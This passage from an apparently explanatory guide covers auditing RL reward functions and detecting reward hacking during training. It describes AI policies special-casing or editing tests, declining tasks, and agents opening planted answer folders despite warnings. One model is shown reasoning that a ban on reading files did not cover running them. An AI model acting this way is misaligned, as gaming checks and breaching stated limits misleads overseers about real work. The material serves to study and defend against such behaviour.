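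Designers can also script strange behaviours by hand and check how the reward scores them, without training a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards in a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75 percent on the rewards for walking and crawling, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written scripts scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place.

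The same behaviour can score differently in different settings, so the list needs several tasks of each kind, including some that look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a driving reward whose flaw appeared when the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A search that picked environments by apparent difficulty was worse at finding such cases.

No list of bad behaviours is complete, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages them in a domain as complex as driving. It helps to look for outcomes that matter to someone but appear in no term of the reward, which Knox and colleagues call missing attributes. For example, a driving reward that measures only progress leaves out how sharply the car accelerates with passengers inside.

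### Step 2: Score the list and compare the order

The designer ranks the behaviours first, before seeing any scores. In the repair job, honest work should come first and declining second, because a bug that the policy declines to fix is at least visibly unfixed. Special-casing comes third because it hides the bug, and test editing comes last because it also damages the tests. The scores for four penalty weights are:

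| Behaviour, in the designer's order | λ = 1 | λ = 4.2 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Special-casing | 0.70 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Editing the tests | 0.05 | −2.99 | −3.75 | −5.65 |
| Agreement with the designer | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

At a weight of 1, special-casing is plainly on top, but only a list that includes it can show this.

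Simple comparisons like this can reveal serious mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of those, they could estimate the scores for a drive that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

Some systems that write reward functions automatically already run a check of this kind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one called CARD. It keeps rollouts from earlier rounds and tests whether each new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. In the repair job, such a check would work only if success were measured by something other than the visible tests. Otherwise, programs that special-case those tests would count as successes.

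### Putting a number on the agreement

The bottom row of the table is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced. It goes through pairs of rollouts, or of behaviours, and counts how often the designer and the reward agree on which is better:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the designer put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number that tie only for the designer. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. At a penalty weight of 1, three of the six pairs agree and three disagree, so the result is 0.

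The coefficient treats every pair as equally important, but training mostly depends on which behaviour ranks first. Weights of 4.2 and 7 both give a coefficient of 0.67, with one pair reversed. At 4.2, that pair is special-casing and declining, and honest work still ranks first. At 7, it is honest work and declining, so the policy gets the most reward by declining. The designer should therefore check separately which behaviour ranks first.

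Adding a potential-based bonus does not change the coefficient if both rollouts in each pair start from the same situation. For the repair job, that means comparing rollouts on the same bug.

Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on the food and water task. In each round they saw how an expert would rank 12 rollouts, then chose between two reward functions. They picked the better one 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. Coefficients calculated from 12 rollouts closely tracked those from 1,200, so the list can be short. But according to the paper, rollouts from one narrow part of the task can hide mistakes elsewhere. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, which real designers don't have.

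In a follow-up closer to real design work, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their reward scored each rollout in 15 pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Seeing the coefficient also didn't save much time, since those six made an average of 44 adjustments and the others made 50. The study assumed that the eight features were enough to describe a good landing, so it could not test whether the coefficient helps when a term is missing.

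### Distances between two reward functions

If a designer already has a trusted reward function, a distance measure can compare it with the new one. The best known is EPIC, by Gleave and colleagues, which gives a distance of zero to rewards that differ only in scale or by a potential-based bonus. It first removes any such bonus from each reward. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The adjusted reward is

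$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

If a potential lowers the reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the first and third terms equally, and they cancel because the third is subtracted. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions and finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 when the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

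Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance $D$ limits the regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function, to at most $16K\lVert R\rVert D/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is the largest factor by which an optimal policy makes any transition more common than it is in the sample.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and true rewards of +1 or −1 on every step, no policy can lose more than 200. Even with $K=1$, the smallest possible value, the limit is 1,600 times the distance, so it is informative only when the distance is below 0.125. An exploit can make the limit much looser. If it appears in one sampled transition in a million and the optimal policy always uses it at some step, $K$ is at least a million. The exploit also hardly affects the correlation, because it is so rare in the sample.

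Later measures address some of EPIC's problems. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines distances that bound worst-case regret from both above and below, so a large distance shows that serious losses are possible. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order when their STARC distance is near 0 and in nearly the opposite order when it is near 1, and that almost all pairs are close to 0.5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC can query a learned reward on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

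Few designers have a trusted reward to compare with, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. For most audits, a ranking of behaviours is easier to get. Measuring the distance between two reward functions is more useful for checking whether a supposedly small patch changed the reward only slightly.

### Step 3: Work out the exchange rates

Penalty weights are easier to judge when the designer converts them into familiar quantities, such as repaired programs or success rates. At a penalty weight λ of 5, one flag subtracts as much reward as five repaired programs add. An honest attempt has a 5 percent chance of a flag, so it loses 0.05λ on average and scores higher than declining only if its success rate exceeds 0.05λ. Special-casing scores 0.90 − 0.20λ, so an honest attempt scores higher than special-casing only if its success rate exceeds 0.90 − 0.15λ.

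| Penalty weight λ | Success rate at which trying beats declining | Success rate at which honest work beats special-casing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% |
| 7 | 35% | Any |

The policy's honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. At a weight of 1 (first row), they would have to succeed two and a half times as often before the reward stopped favouring special-casing. At a weight of 5 (second row), the reward favours honest attempts by only a small margin, which harder bugs could erase by lowering the success rate.

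Knox and colleagues used the same idea to measure how much risk a driving reward accepts. They take a gamble with a good outcome $C$ and a bad outcome $A$, and a safe option $B$, and solve for the probability $p$ of the good outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as the safe option:

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a rollout. In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a safe trip, $p$, is 5/6. So even with a penalty of 50, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car crashes on almost one trip in six.

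Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into kilometres driven per crash for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be judged acceptable. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but neither matters much when the gap is this large.

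A realistic crash penalty might teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Raising the penalty gradually would be risky for the repair job, because at any weight below 4 either test editing or special-casing scores highest, and the policy might learn one of them early.

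The exchange rates between reward terms have to hold over whole rollouts. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study compared how good each state was in itself, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These values are reasonable as a judgement of the four states, but the optimal policy under them is to stand by the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step.

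The exchange rates are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them, and both the success rate and the flag rate change as the policy learns. The audit also provides no exchange rate for behaviours that nobody listed.

### Step 4: Change one term at a time

The designer now removes, halves and doubles each term in turn, and notes which behaviour comes out on top. For the repair job with a penalty weight of 5, the results are:

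| Change | Highest-scoring behaviour | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Honest attempt | 0.05 |
| Remove the penalty | Editing the tests | 1.00 |
| Halve the penalty | Special-casing | 0.40 |
| Double the penalty | Declining | 0 |
| Remove the task score | Declining | 0 |

Honest work earns the highest reward only in the first row, so the reward depends on a fairly precise weight, and the designer would do better to improve the detector than to keep adjusting λ. Halving or doubling a weight of 1 still leaves special-casing with the highest reward, so a small adjustment won't fix that version.

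This test is particularly useful for terms that are supposed to guide learning without changing the goal. If removing such a term changes which behaviour is best, the term is changing the goal. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 driving papers rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of results. None of the eight papers they examined closely kept these terms separate from the true objective. One of those eight reported that its cars took poor racing lines partly because the reward encouraged them to move towards the middle of the track.

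A term may be redundant if removing it changes nothing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. But two overlapping terms can each make the other look unnecessary, so the designer should also try removing them together. Removing terms cannot show that the reward is missing one.

### Step 5: Read the untrained policy's best-scoring rollouts

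The first four steps all depend on the list. To look beyond it, the designer can run the untrained policy many times on each task and read the rollouts with the highest rewards. Developers normally use this kind of selection, called best-of-N sampling, to improve a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that it can make reward hacking worse when the reward model is flawed, because the highest score may come from the flaw. This tendency is useful in an audit, where the designer is trying to find such flaws.

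Somebody has to read the rollouts, because the scores don't distinguish good work from exploits. Among the answers with the highest rewards in Beigi and colleagues' coding experiments, 303 gamed the tests and 2 were genuine, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

Hard tasks are the best place to look for special-casing that earns full reward, because few honest attempts succeed on them. Suppose the untrained policy special-cases in 1 percent of rollouts and otherwise works honestly, with the same detector and the same 90 percent pass rate for special-casing. About 1 percent of the rollouts with full reward are special-cased on a bug where honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent on a bug where they succeed 2 percent of the time. A designer who read ten of the full-reward rollouts on the harder bug would almost certainly find a special-cased one.

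Sampling rarely finds behaviours that the policy hardly ever tries. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A full training run, with tens of thousands of rollouts, would probably contain several instances. An automated attacker searches more widely than sampling does, but for attacks rather than lazy work.

It is also hard to predict from a sample how soon an exploit will become common during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Some policies with higher hacking rates before training had a later onset than policies with lower rates. With the same starting policy, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and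 the number of rollouts per problem.

Their alternative is a small simulator. For each problem, it stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, and it uses data from real runs to model how each batch of results shifts those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the plan itself. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking took over.

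This could save a designer a lot of computing time, but it requires reference runs on the same problems and a detector that already recognises the hack. It can forecast when an exploit will spread only if the exploit is known.

### Step 6: Solve a small version exactly

In a small enough environment, a computer can find the best policy without any training. The usual method, value iteration, repeatedly estimates the highest total reward available from each state until the estimates stop changing. The search covers every possible policy, including those nobody thought of.

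Booth and colleagues checked the rewards that their 30 experts submitted by using value iteration to find the best policy under each one. They then tested whether that policy fed the agent as well as the best policy under the true objective. In a small grid, 83 percent of the rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners. Nearly all of the experts had added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

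The repair job has far too many states to solve, but a simplified version can be solved by hand. Suppose the policy can run the tests before deciding whether to submit, and the detector reads only submitted programs. The policy can try an honest repair, submit it if the tests pass, and otherwise try special-casing or withdraw. A passing honest repair is then worth 1 − 0.05λ, and a passing special-cased program 1 − 0.20λ.

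At a weight of 4.2, those values are 0.79 and 0.16. The best plan is to try honestly first, special-case if that fails, and withdraw only if both fail. It earns

$$0.3\times 0.79+0.7\times 0.9\times 0.16\approx 0.34$$

This is nearly four times the 0.09 for an honest attempt, which ranked highest in the original list at that weight. The policy would submit special-cased programs for 63 percent of bugs. Nobody listed this behaviour because it combines two that were already on the list. In this version, special-casing stops being worthwhile only when λ exceeds 5. The upper limit also moves. A policy that withdraws its failures avoids the false flags on them, so declining outright is not best until λ reaches 20.

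The weakness of this step is that the solver searches only the actions the designer put into the small version. It can combine known behaviours in new ways, but it can't find an action the designer left out, such as replacing a system program.

### Step 7: Repeat the audit after every patch

A patch that fixes one comparison can break another that passed before. Suppose the designer keeps λ at 1 and adds a second detector aimed at special-casing. It flags 60 percent of special-casing and 10 percent of honest attempts, but never flags edited tests. With a weight of 1.5 on the new penalty, honest work scores highest at 0.10, followed by test editing at 0.05 and special-casing at −0.20. With a weight of 2.5, honest work falls to 0, and test editing again scores highest at 0.05. A designer who rechecked only special-casing would see its score drop to −0.80 and conclude that the heavier penalty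 was better.

A designer who repeats the audit and adjusts the reward until every listed behaviour scores as intended may overfit the reward to the list. Knox and colleagues raise a similar concern about adjusting a reward to suit the agents trained on it. All eight teams that described their design process to them had done this. One precaution is to set aside some of the listed behaviours when choosing patches and score them only at the end.

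Even a careful audit can miss problems that surface during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers had audited the environments before launch. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some public environments leaked their answers, for example by including the names of hidden tests in the feedback or leaving reference solutions on another branch of the project. A designer could search for leaks like these in advance. Other environments had faults mostly unrelated to exploits, such as missing problem text, so the number of fixes overstates how many exploits the first audit missed.

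## How can side effects be caught during training?

Total reward rises during training whether the policy is getting better at the task or has found an easier way to score, so it is a poor indicator of side effects. A designer can catch them by recording each reward term separately, tracking a held-out measure, and counting how often the policy declines a task, shortens its work or triggers a penalty. Comparison runs without the new penalty help show whether the penalty caused the change.

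### What to record

Suppose that another behaviour replaces half of the policy's honest attempts in the repair job. The replacement is special-casing when the penalty weight λ is 1, and declining the task when λ is 7. For the last row, we assume that every honest pass is a genuine repair.

| Signal | λ = 1, all honest | λ = 1, half special-casing | λ = 7, all honest | λ = 7, half declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
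| Total reward | 0.25 | 0.475 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Task score | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Rollouts flagged | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Tasks declined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Genuine repairs | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |

In both cases, the total reward rises while genuine repairs halve. The separate terms are more informative, because special-casing raises both the task score and the flag rate, while declining lowers both. A designer who watched only the flag rate would see declining as an improvement. Counting genuine repairs requires a held-out measure, such as a hidden set of tests.

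Response length, the number of commands run and the share of rollouts that open a test file can reveal the milder forms of over-avoidance, and they are easy to track because the logs already contain them. Each measure should be split by task difficulty, since a policy may decline only the hard bugs, which would barely change the average.

Recording only the exploit is risky even when the detector is good. In some of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the penalty rose with the detector's score, up to twice the reward for correct code. In four out of ten of those runs, the model ended up returning only incorrect programs.

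### Reward that rises while quality falls

The best-known evidence for keeping a held-out measure comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its "gold" scores and trained smaller preference models on those labels. They then trained policies with a small model's score as the reward and tracked the gold score, which they never used as a reward.

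The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. Quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the best policy appears at about 37 percent of the distance at which all gains are lost. Without a penalty for drifting, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so by this formula a run that continues until quality is back where it began lasts nearly three times as long as it should.

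Larger preference models and more training data reduced the decline. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model did not raise the gold score it reached at any given distance from that model. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have worsened it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law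 for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Designers therefore cannot calculate the peak for a new reward in advance and have to measure quality during training.

### Changes that smaller runs do not predict

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. With five of the rewards, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell because the policy's behaviour changed suddenly once its network passed a certain size.

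In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars instead of the average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. A designer who tested only the small networks would have missed this.

These jumps occurred between networks of different sizes, not between steps of one run. The study reports a more gradual change with longer training in the Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the training reward and then fell. In most of the simulations, the two rewards were positively correlated even for policies that exploited the faulty training reward, so a positive correlation is little evidence that a policy isn't exploiting it.

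Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested three versions of this method on five tasks. Each version had a 74 to 89 percent chance of telling bad policies from acceptable ones on some tasks, but a chance below 60 percent on at least one. Guessing would give 50 percent. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

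Deng and colleagues' simulator carried over from a small model to a larger one, but only for known exploits, and nobody had thought to look for the stopped-car behaviour.

### When a penalty stops firing

If a detector flags fewer and fewer rollouts, the policy may have abandoned the exploit, or the detector may no longer recognise it. The flag rate cannot distinguish these. Let $e$ be the share of rollouts with the exploit, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate:

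$$\text{flag rate}=e\,d+(1-e)\,f$$

Suppose 20 percent of rollouts contain the exploit, and the detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest rollouts. It then flags 23 percent of all rollouts. That rate falls to 5 percent if the exploit disappears, but it also falls to 5 percent if the exploit stays at 20 percent and the detector's catch rate drops to 5 percent.

Reading rollouts that the detector did not flag shows which case applies. In the second case, one in five of these rollouts would contain the exploit, so a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one example. If an exploit appeared in only 2 percent of rollouts, a sample of about 150 would be needed for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

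A second detector that never contributes to the reward is cheaper than having someone read the outputs, but it may fail along with the first. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policies had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34 percent.

### Planting exploits that a program can check

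Another way around the ambiguity is to put a known exploit into the environment and log every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. A layer of software between the model and the game gives the model a small file system to explore. Every action passes through this layer, so a program can check it against a rule for each planted exploit, and no judge has to interpret the transcript.

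The games had four kinds of exploit. Single-player games contained a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code, or both. In two-player games, the model could read a file containing its opponent's instructions, or write to a file whose contents the opponent would see on its next turn. Twelve models each played five series of three games in every environment. A series counted as hacked if the model used a planted exploit at least once.

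The average hack rate was 17.2 percent, with model averages from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. Models exploited the source-code bugs most often, at 34.8 percent, and wrote to the opponent's file least often, at 3.8 percent. In separate experiments, most models hacked more on harder games. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Testing tasks in isolation could therefore underestimate how often an agent hacks over a long session.

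The benchmark also reports how often each model wins the games in which it does not hack. If a model hacks mainly when it is losing, this win rate overstates its skill because it leaves out the model's hardest games.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 programming and system tasks. They added a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests, as if left there by accident, and used the operating system's file monitoring to log each access. They ran five agents on every task with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs that accessed the planted files.

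| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "There may be a leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read the admin folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The second column of figures is the most realistic, because a designer who knew the exact leak could remove it. In those runs, half of the first accesses came within the first quarter of the agent's work. Even under the most specific warning, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that a ban on reading the files did not cover running them.

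The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note's text, as printed in the paper, only explains what the files are for. An agent that opened the folder without a warning may not have known it was off limits. Roth and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in the games, where a model may open a file out of curiosity. The log shows that an agent opened a file, but not why it did so or whether it used what it read.

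There are stronger reasons to doubt that planted exploits represent natural ones. The designer decides how easy planted exploits are to find, and in the games, models hacked less often when the exploits were harder to find. Models also rank differently depending on the exploit. Of four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the terminal tasks but least often on a benchmark of impossible programming tasks, where all four hacked in 78 to 100 percent of cases. On a third benchmark, none hacked in more than 2 percent of cases.

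Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because an agent could cheat without touching the folder. That bound holds for tasks with the folder in place, but the true rate could be lower in ordinary tasks without a leaked answer key. Reading an answer key is an exploit, so the log doesn't detect shortcuts such as special-casing.

Neither study trained a policy. To use planted exploits during training, designers should probably test saved copies of the policy on them and leave those rollouts out of the updates. Otherwise, rewarding the planted exploit would teach the policy to use it, while penalizing it might teach the policy to avoid just that one folder, and the measurement would then lose its value.

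### Checking whether an answer still fits the request

The starting model can sometimes help reveal lazy work, which a planted exploit cannot do. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that combine a request with constraints, such as explaining something while including exactly five numbers. A program can check the numbers but not the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than "0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the constraint but scored 2 out of 10 for quality. The same model scored 9.33 when given the request without the constraint.

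Their diagnosis starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right reflects whether the answer meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second reflects how likely the answer is as a response to the request, and the reward leaves it out. To estimate this second term, the team gives the request, without the constraints, to a frozen copy of the starting model and averages the log-probability the model assigns to each token of the answer.

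The results for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show how this signal behaves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the quality.

| Reward used in training | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1 to 10) | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and a direct bonus for likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
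| Verifier and a bonus within a range | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the verifier alone, the reward improved while quality fell. Across five model settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent and quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell even on prompts whose constraints the model had already met before training. Both the log-probability and the length were warning signs. An average log-probability of −1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22 percent per token, and −5.91 to about 0.3 percent.

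Directly rewarding likelihood created a new shortcut. The model wrote long, repetitive answers, which are easy to predict, and quality fell further than with the verifier alone. Designers who monitor likelihood should therefore worry about a large change in either direction.

The team's method, CALIF, sets a likelihood range for each prompt. The lower limit is the likelihood of the starting model's answer to the request with the constraints, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer without them. An answer that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood is within the range. It gets only the verifier's reward if its likelihood is below the range, and no reward if it is above. Averaged over the five settings, quality held at 4.59 and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6 percent, a gain less than half as large as with the verifier alone. Some of the verifier's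 larger gain was presumably worth little, since it came from answers that barely addressed the request.

Yoon and colleagues compared three released OLMo 3 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning and found the same warning signs in all three. The method relies on the starting model already answering the request well, so it suits training that adds constraints to familiar tasks. When training is meant to teach the policy something new, good answers may also be unlikely under the starting model. Once likelihood is part of the reward, it is no longer a held-out measure.

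### Inferring what the policy has learned to pursue

The reward formula states what earns points, but a policy may have learned to pursue only some of it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward that a trained policy appears to follow from its answers alone. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training. A separate network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score:

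$$P(\text{answer } i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The score $R$ works only if it is high for whatever training made more common. For instance, if training has taught the policy to pad its answers, padding has to raise the score.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits the score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. The designer supplies examples of known hacking, and the method looks for features that add to the reward in those examples, with an average contribution at least two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

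The team tested the reconstruction by training models on five known preference models and comparing the recovered scores with the real ones. The rank correlations between the recovered and real scores were between 0.81 and 0.89. Of the answers in the top tenth under one score, 89 to 93 percent were also in the top tenth under the other. This overlap matters because exploits tend to be among the highest-scoring answers.

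The part of the score that came from suspicious features separated hacked from normal answers with a probability of 0.86 to 0.91. For overlong answers the probability was 0.88, compared with 0.79 from measuring length alone. Retraining with a penalty on those features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90 percent.

Beigi and colleagues describe the method as an audit after training, because it needs a policy whose behaviour has already changed. A designer could apply it to a copy of the policy saved partway through training, but the reconstruction worked best with about 50,000 pairs of answers, so frequent checks would take a lot of computation. The method also needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less likely to reveal a new problem than to explain a known one in detail.

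### Runs to compare, and how many

A change that follows a new penalty may have happened anyway. Baldo and colleagues' counsellor developed many of its formulaic habits with or without penalties. Wong and colleagues compare each defended policy with the model before training, a policy trained with the exploit available but without a defence, and a policy trained with the exploit removed. If a change also appears in the undefended run, the penalty probably did not cause it. The run with the exploit removed shows how much honest learning was possible, so a defended policy that falls well short of it has probably lost correct work.

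Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the problems. On Wong and colleagues' easiest problems, only six of ten undefended runs ended in hacking. At that rate, a designer who tried one seed would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no hacking and concluding that the reward was safe. With three seeds, the chance of seeing no hacking falls to about 6 percent. If only one run in five ends in hacking, a designer would see none in three runs about half the time, and none in ten runs 11 percent of the time.

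Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 GPU hours each, for models of at most 4 billion parameters. For a large model, a designer may have enough compute for only one full run. The comparison runs then have to be shorter or use smaller models, so they may miss side effects that appear only in the full run, as the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found illustrate.

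Large developers also have more faults to deal with. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document for reports that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. When problems arrive this quickly, someone has to decide beforehand which ones should interrupt a run.

### Saved checkpoints and stopping rules

If someone notices a new behaviour late in a run, the designer can test older checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) to find out when it began. A binary search through eight checkpoints takes about three tests, provided the behaviour did not come and go. Reading rollouts from just before and just after the change usually gives the best clue to its cause. The sample should include random rollouts as well as those with the highest reward, because if the policy has started to decline tasks, this will not show up in the high-scoring ones.

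A stopping rule states in advance which measurement will end or pause the run. Without one, researchers can easily keep training while the reward rises and dismiss a falling held-out score as noise. Two definitions from the experiments could serve as starting points. Deng and colleagues' threshold of half of all rollouts is convenient for research but late for a warning. Wong and colleagues count a run as failed when exploits outnumber correct answers or when correct answers fall below half of their starting rate. The second condition is more useful for detecting side effects because it would also catch a policy that no longer attempts the task.

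The threshold has to allow for chance. If the designer tests 200 rollouts at each check and 30 percent are genuine repairs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two checks on separate tasks has a standard error of about 4.6. For the repair job, a reasonable rule would be to pause if, on two checks in a row, genuine repairs are more than 9 points below an earlier reference check or declined tasks exceed 10 percent. The reference should not be the highest score so far, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. For the same reason, a designer who picks the best checkpoint on one set of tasks should measure its quality again on another set.

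Limiting the length of a training run can help when the exploit is known. Deng and colleagues' simulator estimates the step by which a fifth of runs will have begun to hack, and the step by which half will have. Even if training stopped at the earlier step, a fifth of runs would already be hacking, so the other checks are still needed.

After pausing training, the designer can return to the last good checkpoint, change the reward and repeat the audit before continuing. Without the return to a checkpoint, the policy would keep using any shortcut it had learned, and the new reward might still score that shortcut above honest attempts on hard tasks.
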